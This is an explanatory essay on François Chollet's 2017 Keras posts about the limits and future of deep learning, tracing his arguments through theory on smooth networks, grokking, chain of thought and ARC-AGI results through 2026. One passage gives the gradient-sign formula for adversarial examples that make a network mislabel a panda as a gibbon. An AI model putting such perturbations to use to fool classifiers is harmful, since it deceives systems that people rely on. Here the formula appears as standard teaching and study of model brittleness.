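# François Chollet's 2017 Keras blog posts on the limitations and future of deep learning

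## What the two posts said

In July 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published two linked essays on the blog of Keras, the software library he had created for building neural networks. Engineers build a neural network, or deep learning model, by combining many simple layers into one function and fitting its numerical weights to examples. In *The limitations of deep learning* Chollet argued that these models learn only smooth mappings close to their training data, and that no amount of data would make them reason. In *The future of deep learning* he predicted that learning systems would come to resemble ordinary computer programs, and that machines would find these programs partly by search.

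Chollet began Keras, his deep learning library, as a small side project in March 2015, he recalled in an interview on freeCodeCamp. By the time he wrote the posts, it had more than 50,000 users. He also did research on computer vision and on machine learning for formal reasoning. A 2016 paper he co-wrote used neural networks to select known statements that might help prove a new one.

Chollet adapted both posts from his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2017), using sections 2 and 3 of its ninth and last chapter, *Conclusions*. He signed each post "May 2017", but they went online two months later, and the book followed in November. His website dates the first post to July 17 and the second to July 18. A reader linked to the second post on the day it came out, in a forum thread titled *The limitations (and the future) of deep learning* (2017), which is also dated July 18. Chollet addressed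 the first post to people who had already worked through the book's first eight chapters, so he explained few of his terms.

### Vectors, layers and the crumpled paper

Chollet bases his argument on a geometric picture of what a network does. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Text can also be represented as points once it has been encoded as numbers.

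A layer moves the points. A basic layer computes

output = relu(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming vector, W is a table of numbers that rotates, stretches or skews the space, b is a vector that shifts it, and relu replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights. The relu step matters more than it looks. Without it, two layers in a row give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). That is a single layer of the same form, so a stack of a hundred would do no more than one. With relu in between, a long chain of simple moves can add up to a very complicated one.

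The weights start out as small random numbers, and training improves them. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the mismatch between the outputs and the correct answers (the loss), changes the weights slightly so that the loss falls, and repeats. In an example from the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), one weight is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 increases the loss to 0.6, while lowering it to 0.25 reduces the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down. Testing every weight this way would take far too long, since there may be billions of them. Gradient descent instead uses calculus to get the right direction for all of them at once, and backpropagation is the procedure that computes those directions. This requires the network's function to be differentiable, which means roughly that a tiny change in a weight makes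 a tiny and predictable change in the loss. Chollet called this "a significant constraint", and most of his case depends on it.

There are 256 to the power of 784 possible pictures of the size just described, and almost none of them look like a digit. A slightly altered 3 is still a 3, and small steps through digit-like pictures lead from any digit to any other. The digits therefore form a manifold, a smooth, lower-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible pictures. Chollet holds that all natural data has this structure, a view called the manifold hypothesis, and in the third edition's chapter on generalization he gives it as the reason deep learning works at all.

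Chollet compared the whole process to a person uncrumpling a paper ball. In the book's fuller version, someone lays a red sheet on a blue one and crumples them together. Each colour stands for one class of data, such as cats or dogs. Each finger movement in the uncrumpling corresponds to a layer, and the full sequence, which leaves the two colours cleanly separated, corresponds to the network.

### Tasks out of reach

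In the first post, Chollet's leading example of a task beyond deep learning was writing software. He imagined a dataset of hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of product descriptions by product managers, each with the source code that a team of engineers wrote to meet it. Even with this data, he wrote, one could not train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the codebase. He then claimed more generally that reasoning (such as programming and the scientific method), long-term planning and algorithmic manipulation of data are out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...". He was a little more guarded about sorting a list, which he called "tremendously difficult" for a network to learn.

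Chollet argued that a network can map one manifold onto another only if a learnable continuous transformation connects them and the training examples cover the space densely. He thought most programs do not meet these conditions, either because no network of practical size can compute them or because such a network exists but training cannot find it, since the transformation is too complex or the right data does not exist. The first claim is about what networks can represent and the second is about what gradient descent can find, so a counterexample to one may not refute the other. He offered no proof of either. He added that more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate some of these issues".

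He then warned against attributing understanding to models. People project beliefs and intentions onto the things around them, so a rock with a smiley face drawn on it seems happy. Similarly, when a model writes a passable caption for a photograph, people suppose that it understands the photograph, and they are surprised when it writes absurd captions for pictures slightly unlike those in its training data.

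His other exhibit was a panda. By altering a photograph of one so slightly that no person would notice, one can get a network to classify it as a gibbon. The example goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues' *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They left the weights θ alone and asked instead how the loss L changes with the pixels of the image x, whose label is y. They kept only the sign of each answer and added a small multiple ε of it to the image:

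x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This pushes the image away from its label. Chollet described a targeted variant, which subtracts the corresponding term for a chosen wrong label t to push the image toward t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both methods. The effect extends beyond one photograph. In a separate test, a different network misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues had altered, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

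Chollet took the panda example as evidence that models are brittle and that they map inputs to outputs very differently from human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded more narrowly that networks fail here because they behave too much like linear functions. The models are clearly brittle on either interpretation, but it is less clear that the example is evidence about reasoning, since recognizing a panda doesn't require it.

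### Local and extreme generalization

Chollet most wanted readers to remember the contrast between local and extreme generalization. He credited neural networks with local generalization, meaning that they can handle new inputs very close to past data, but their outputs quickly stop making sense beyond that. He described extreme generalization as the human ability to adapt to radically new situations with very little or no new data. People can picture a horse wearing jeans, or think through what they would do if they won the lottery, without having experienced either. Chollet attributed this ability to abstract models of the world, which people can use to simulate and compare possible futures.

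Chollet gave the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A network learning the launch parameters would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to cover the space of possible inputs densely, whereas humans work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts. A network controlling a human body would learn to avoid cars only after many thousands of deaths, and would have to relearn most of this in a new city.

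The comparison somewhat favors the engineers, who start with several centuries of inherited mechanics, whereas the network starts from random weights. Part of the gap is therefore in prior knowledge rather than in the ability to generalize. Still, the example makes clear what Chollet meant by his terms, and it makes the claim testable, because one can measure how much new data a system needs when the situation is unlike anything in its past.

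### The predictions

The second post was Chollet's answer to these limits. He called it "a completely speculative post" and offered its predictions for the "medium term" because he found them "interesting and actionable in the present", not because he expected all of them to come true. He made five main predictions.

1. Models will become more like programs. Chollet began with the recurrent neural network, which applies the same transformation again and again to a sequence, and which he described as a geometric transformation inside a for loop. Programmers write that one loop in by hand. He imagined networks free to use a large stock of algorithmic primitives, the basic operations from which programmers build larger programs, among them branches, loops, variables, sorting and long-term storage on disk. The outcome would be a hybrid system, with algorithmic modules for reasoning and geometric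 ones for intuition. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, was his early example, though there engineers had written the search procedure themselves and only certain submodules learned from data. Future systems would learn the whole, with little or no human involvement.

2. Program synthesis will take off. In program synthesis a search algorithm goes through a large space of possible programs until it finds one that meets a specification, often a set of input-output pairs. Chollet expected renewed interest "in the next few years", and in particular a crossover with deep learning in which the search would produce neural networks enriched with algorithmic primitives. He thought this "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code".

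3. Training will go beyond backpropagation. A program full of branches and loops is not differentiable as a whole, so gradient descent cannot train all of it. Chollet named genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and some kinds of reinforcement learning as existing alternatives. Gradient descent would survive for the differentiable parts, and he expected researchers to make it more efficient by training modules separately.

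4. Software will design model architectures. Engineers in 2017 spent much of their time choosing the number, order and size of layers. Chollet regarded this as a simple search problem, because the engineer already knows what counts as success. More ambitious systems would evolve the architecture and the weights together. He exempted the preparation of data, which often requires knowledge of the field and of what the engineer wants, and he expected engineers to move on to harder questions, such as how to express a business goal as a loss function.

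5. Systems will draw on a shared library of reusable subroutines. When a programmer has solved a problem once, others can download the solution. Chollet imagined a system that notices when it keeps developing similar subroutines for different tasks, writes an abstract version and stores it for later use. Given a new task, it would assemble a model from these parts with very little data. This was to be the road to extreme generalization.

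The five ideas depend on one another. Chollet derived the third from the first, because only program-like models need a training method other than gradient descent, and the library in the fifth would hold algorithmic parts as well as geometric ones. If networks could do the work of programs while remaining differentiable, there would be much less reason for the rest.

He ended by saying that one could regard such a perpetually learning system as an artificial general intelligence, then added, "don't expect any singularitarian robot apocalypse to ensue: that's a pure fantasy". He wrote that the fear came from misunderstandings of both intelligence and technology, but that a critique of it did not belong in the post. He therefore dismissed the fear without arguing the point, directly after describing a machine that accumulates abilities in any subject.

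Chollet did publish an argument in November 2017, in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, responded on December 6 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One of its objections was that self-improvement is only one of several considerations in how quickly AI might gain ability, since Go programs had recently become much stronger very quickly without it. This objection is also relevant to the July remark, because even a good case against runaway self-improvement would not by itself show that every kind of AI catastrophe is a fantasy.

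### Other doubters, and the later wording

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, opened *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) with Chollet's December 2017 remark that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Marcus listed ten concerns, including the need for huge amounts of data and the difficulty of telling causes from correlations, and counted Chollet among a growing number of researchers who had begun to stress such limits. Their views were not wholly independent, since Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on the paper.

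Marcus added experimental evidence, of which Chollet's post had little. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted distracting sentences into passages that models had to answer questions about, and mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A team at the company Vicarious had found that a system trained to play the video game Breakout failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

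Marcus also revisited his 1997 test, in which he trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, but showed them only even numbers. They handled other even numbers but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always zero, so the networks had never been trained to output a one in that position. A person sees the rule at once, which makes this a very clear example of local generalization, though the networks were tiny even by 2018 standards.

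Marcus and Chollet both wanted hybrid systems. Marcus wanted to draw more on psychology and on the machinery that infants may be born with, while Chollet hoped that systems would learn nearly everything themselves.

Marcus placed the limit between interpolation, which means answering for a new input by blending what was learned from nearby examples, and extrapolation beyond those examples. The word "interpolation" appears in neither of Chollet's posts, although people often credit them with the same vocabulary. He wrote instead of "dense sampling" and of situations close to past data. He used "interpolation" in later statements of the argument, such as the third edition's chapter on generalization, where he says that networks generalize by interpolating on a learned manifold and that this yields only local generalization.

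That edition, which Watson and Chollet published in September 2025, keeps the core of the 2017 case. Its chapter on the limits and future of deep learning still has the chain of continuous transformations, the panda and the moon rocket, often in the same sentences, and it repeats the dismissal of a robot apocalypse almost word for word. It replaces the codebase example with the addition of two long numbers to illustrate the difficulty with programs. Chollet writes of the problems he raised in 2017 that "we're still struggling with them today", even with models four or five orders of magnitude larger, because the models are still curves that gradient descent fits to data. He makes one large exception for systems that use test-time adaptation, meaning that they search, reason or train further on the problem they are given. He writes that these systems showed the first signs of "genuine fluid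 intelligence" at the end of 2024.

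## Does a smooth function rule out reasoning?

### The argument in steps

A network with L layers computes the function

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1

which means that layer f_1 acts on the input, f_2 acts on the result, and so on up to f_L. In this notation, the argument of Chollet's first Keras post comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each layer is a simple continuous function, so the whole chain f is continuous as well.
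2. For most programs, no chain of practical size gives the right outputs.
3. Even where a suitable chain exists, training may not find its weights.
4. Training needs examples that densely cover the possible inputs.
5. Therefore reasoning, long-term planning and algorithmic work are out of reach, however much data there is.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, except that relu has a corner at zero. None of premises 2 to 4 follows from continuity without further argument, though Chollet presents them as consequences of it.

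The conclusion also needs a step that he leaves out, from most programs to the useful ones. "Most programs" covers every possible program, and almost all of those are useless, just as almost all possible pictures are noise. A network could fail on nearly all of them and still handle the ones people care about. Chollet wrote in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* that the space of useful programs "may look a lot like a continuous manifold", though he meant this as a reason to let networks guide a search for programs.

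### Sorting with relu

Sorting was Chollet's own example of an algorithm that networks struggle with, so it makes a fair test of premise 2. Since relu(x) = max(0, x), a network can compute the larger and the smaller of two numbers exactly:

max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a)
min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b)

If a = 5 and b = 2, the larger is 5 + relu(−3) = 5 + 0 = 5, and the smaller is 5 − relu(3) = 5 − 3 = 2. The two formulas make a comparator, which puts the smaller of two numbers first. Three comparators sort any three numbers if they act on positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list (5, 4, 2) becomes (4, 5, 2), then (4, 2, 5), then (2, 4, 5). After two comparators the largest number is always last, and the third comparator puts the other two in order. The number not being compared at each step can pass through the layer unchanged, because x = relu(x) − relu(−x).

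The same scheme sorts n numbers with n(n − 1)/2 comparators. That is 45 for ten numbers and 499,500 for a thousand, which is small next to networks with billions of weights. Sorting a list of fixed length is therefore a continuous function, and a network of practical size can represent it exactly.

Some related tasks do involve jumps, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. The answer flips where the numbers are equal, and no continuous function can do that. But for whole numbers, the expression relu(b − a) − relu(b − a − 1) equals 1 when b is larger and 0 otherwise. It changes from 0 to 1 between whole numbers, where there are no inputs. Digits, letters and lines of code are separate in the same way, and a continuous function can take any values at separate points. Chollet concedes this in the 2025 edition, comparing it to fitting a polynomial with enough coefficients through any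 set of points.

So continuity doesn't exclude discrete logic. Premise 2 holds only as a limit on size. The three comparators above cannot sort four numbers, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, because the program contains a loop and the network doesn't. I also chose the weights by hand, so the construction doesn't show that gradient descent would find them from examples. Chollet's later claims are about these two gaps. In 2025 he wrote that a network can learn to sort five numbers only with a massive amount of data and will still make occasional mistakes, and that sorting ten would mean retraining it completely. He doesn't describe any experiment that supports this.

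### Covering the inputs

Premise 4 is very demanding if taken literally. Ten points per axis means 10 points on a line, 100 in a square and ten billion in ten dimensions. No dataset could cover the 784 dimensions of the digit pictures this way, yet networks classify new digits almost perfectly.

Chollet answers, in the generalization chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, that the examples only have to cover the manifold on which the data lie. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the number of dimensions of such manifolds from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Each photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection, consists of 150,528 numbers, but the estimates for the manifold ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions. In a test with computer-generated pictures of dogs, networks needed more examples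 when the manifold had more dimensions, but enlarging the pictures hardly changed the number needed.

This is good evidence for Chollet's account of why deep learning works, but it supports his premise less well. Ten points per axis in 26 dimensions would still take 10^26 images, and ImageNet has about a million training images, or fewer than two points per axis. If networks can learn from that, "dense" must mean something much weaker than it seems to.

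A dispute over the word "interpolation" raised the same difficulty. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it equals some weighted average of training points. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a known theorem implies that when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

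Real images behaved similarly. Balestriero and his co-authors took the 512 features that a trained image network computes for each picture and kept a random few. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They concluded that working models almost always extrapolate, so interpolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes. They also anticipated the objection that images lie on a manifold. Even a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions needs exponentially many samples before a new point on it is likely to fall inside the hull.

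Chollet, however, means interpolation along the manifold that the network has learned, not between raw pixels. As he points out, averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't give a digit. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, cited the 2017 post and tested interpolation in the learned space. He trained small image classifiers, then compressed the 128 values in their last hidden layer to find how few numbers would preserve accuracy. Eight were enough, and sometimes four. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Distance to the nearest training examples, which is closer to what Chollet had called local generalization, predicted errors better than whether an image lay inside the hull.

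The two results are compatible because one concerns the space of features and the other a compressed version of that space. A blog post that reproduces the 2021 calculations, also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), quotes David Hume on disputes that last because the two sides attach different ideas to the same words, which seems to be the case here.

To defend the claim that networks only handle inputs close to their training data, Bonnasse-Gahot measured closeness in a space that the network itself had built during training. If any input that a network handles well counts as close for that reason, no result could disprove the claim. A real test requires deciding in advance which inputs count as new, for example by withholding some sums or by using longer numbers than any in training.

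### Learning an exact method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a test of the first kind on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. They used a small, single-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions.

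There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but most of the others wrong, as expected from memorization. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network did it. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and to add the angles. In the simplest version, 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. For a and b the network gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on

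cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 2π/113 times a whole number. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. With one value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so the network uses five, whose waves add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

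Sines and cosines are very smooth, so this is a clear counterexample to the idea that gradient descent on a smooth function can yield only rough guesses. Chollet could reply that the network interpolates along a circle. That may be a fair description, but it would mean that interpolation on the right manifold can be an exact algorithm, and his argument relies on the two being different.

The result has limits. Every number appeared in dozens of training pairs, so the network was filling gaps in a table and was never tested on a new number. It also failed to generalize without regularization, in this case a penalty on large weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation, by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing mechanism competes with a general one and the penalty favors the more efficient one. Their explanation correctly predicted two further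 effects, one of which is that networks can revert from the general method to memorization.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues found much less encouraging results for ordinary multiplication in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on unseen problems of those sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on solutions with every intermediate step written out.

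Dziri and colleagues' explanation was that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen. Partly correct answers are consistent with this. For example, a model can learn to get the last digit of a product right without doing the rest of the multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. They also argued that errors build up over long calculations. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, all the steps in a hundred-step calculation will be right only about 37% of the time.

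They also looked for grokking in two long training runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000, but saw no improvement on larger problems. It is hard to say how much this proves. The longer run updated the weights 420,000 times, far more than the modular addition network needed, but passed through the data only 60 times, compared with that network's 10,000. The modular addition experiment also couldn't test for improvement on larger problems, because there are none modulo 113.

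In 2025, Chollet cited *Faith and Fate* for the claim that large language models are "entirely incapable of performing function composition". This claim goes beyond the paper's evidence, in which models composed steps almost perfectly at familiar problem sizes but failed at unfamiliar ones. The models also date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026.

His own figure for addition is even harder to assess. He writes that leading language models reach only about 70% accuracy when they don't run code, but he doesn't give a source, name the models or say how long the numbers were, and accuracy depends heavily on length. He also says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums guesses by interpolation and never encodes the steps taught in primary school. Work by Quirke and Barez, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarizes, suggests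 otherwise. They found that transformers split long addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different methods for different positions. This differs considerably from the school method, but it does use place value.

### The loop around the network

The argument also doesn't apply to language models, because premise 1 describes only part of them. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) write a transformer's hidden layers as the same kind of chain, f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. The chain produces a score for every possible next token, and the scores change smoothly with the numbers that go in. The software then picks one token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the scores can switch the choice, so this step isn't continuous.

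The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the procedure as

f^0(x) = x
f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

where x is the original text, f gives the next token and the dot joins it to the end. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is a series of such steps. The number of layers stays the same, but the number of times the text goes through them can grow with the problem.

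Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a network must give the final order from the list of swaps. To answer immediately, the network must process all the swaps in a fixed number of layers, but if it writes down the order after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculated what this adds, depending on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n.

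| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

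The top row is a precise form of Chollet's premise 2 that he did not have in 2017. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed transformer that answers immediately can follow every such machine, or tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, for inputs of every length. This limit comes from the fixed number of steps and has little to do with smoothness. It also doesn't explain the failures at multiplication, because multiplication, like sorting, is in TC⁰.

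The loop may matter more than the discrete choice of tokens. Looped transformers pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly without writing any tokens. According to results that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews, they can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds, so repeating a smooth step is enough to get past the fixed-depth limit.

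Chollet partly saw this in the second Keras post, where he granted that recurrent networks have "slightly less limitations" than plain ones because of their loop. He still thought them "extremely limited" because each step was differentiable. The theory of looped transformers counts against that reason. He wanted to add loops, branches and variables, and he expected them to come from models that were no longer differentiable as a whole, but chain of thought supplies rough versions of them. The text serves as memory, and what the model has already written can determine what it does next and when it stops.

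These proofs do not establish whether training would find suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal show only that such weights exist, by constructing a transformer that imitates a computer, with one token per step. They assume an idealized form of attention, a small change to the standard design, and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. GPT-3 failed on larger multiplications even after training on written-out steps, which shows that training may not find such weights. Premise 3 is therefore the part of Chollet's argument that the theory does not refute.

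## How models did on the tasks placed out of reach

Whether training finds suitable weights is an empirical question, and Chollet suggested several tasks to try in his first post. The most concrete was writing software. He thought that even millions of examples could not train a network to turn a product description into a codebase.

### Software from a description

The coding systems of 2026 don't test exactly this claim. They learn from vast amounts of text and code, most of it without a matching description, and they build a codebase in steps. A coding agent writes some files, runs them, reads the error messages and makes corrections, so its success doesn't show that a single pass through a network would have been enough.

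But Chollet meant the example to show that deep learning models could not program, whatever data they were trained on, and that broader claim was wrong. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) attributed the commercial success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex to models that reason before they answer, and expected AI agents to transform software engineering. Chollet co-founded the foundation, a nonprofit that runs his benchmarks.

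The foundation also explained why models succeeded at programming early. It argued that reasoning models can automate work wherever the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both conditions, because public code is plentiful and anyone can run a program against tests. Chollet's imagined dataset met only the first, because it gave the network finished code to imitate but no way to test its own attempts.

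There is still a large gap between writing working code and doing a professional's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is only indirect evidence about software, because Epoch does research and doesn't build products, but engineers also have to notice when their first attempt is poor.

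### Open problems and long games

Mathematics is a cleaner test of reasoning, because an open problem has no published answer for a model to memorize and software can check every step of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported. The proof checker Lean verified both proofs. Attempts cost up to $300 each, and extra runs that didn't count toward the score cost more than $220,000.

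Two out of 68 is a low success rate, but Chollet had said reasoning was out of reach altogether. The proofs may only recombine techniques from the training data, but most proofs by people probably recombine known techniques too.

The evidence on long-term planning comes mostly from games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It also completed a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Both games belong to familiar genres, however, and a model trained on thousands of guides to similar games is not in a radically new situation.

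### A test that nobody can study for

Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well people and machines handle new situations. A task usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow or to keep only the largest shape. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%.

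The design blocks memorization. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. Three examples are far too few for ordinary training. The organizers keep the scoring tasks private. The tasks require only what small children know about objects, shapes and counting, not language or facts.

For five years the results were much as the 2017 post suggested they would be. Chollet estimates in Deep Learning with Python that base language models, which answer without extra reasoning or search, grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025. Their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%.

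In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% on ARC-AGI at a cost of about $200 per task. With 172 times as much computing it scored 88%, at over $20,000 per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private tasks, so the second run would have cost more than $2 million. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, which share the test's format but not its rules.

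Chollet called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also thought it involved a lot of brute force, and later compared it to "cracking a code with a supercomputer". He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test.

That version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It keeps the original's format, but its rules take several steps to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per task, up from 30. The released o3 scored 3% at its medium setting, while typical people averaged 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026 the best models scored above 90%.

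The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The private tasks then closely resemble many that the model has trained on, and Chollet had always said that networks do well in this situation. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a task. This matches the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show how much of its score depended on it.

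### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The private games deliberately use mechanics that the public ones lack. To check for novelty, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

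The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves that the model made, with a cap for models that do better than people. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between moves is free. Each move gives the player one more piece of information about an unfamiliar situation, so the score comes close to measuring what Chollet had called extreme generalization.

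When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, went wrong. They kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game with a false theory of what clicking did, then kept applying it on the second level and never recovered. These failures look very much like the local generalization described in the 2017 post.

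They did not last long, as these scores from ARC Prize's *Results* show.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
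| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

In July, GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the second version and could barely play the third. Practice on grid puzzles may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI blamed the way ARC Prize ran the test.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and runs its tools. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the notes in its visible replies. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated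 that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize had good reason to be strict, because a score achieved with a harness can partly reflect the insight of the people who built the harness. In an earlier trial, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

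The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with OpenAI's settings. The table above evidently uses the second kind of score for GPT-6, and may do so for the November models.

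Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. With OpenAI's settings, it would be 99.9% with roughly 30%, according to an OpenAI estimate that a commenter quoted in a forum thread titled *GPT-6 Astra*. Either way, the improvement took about two months.

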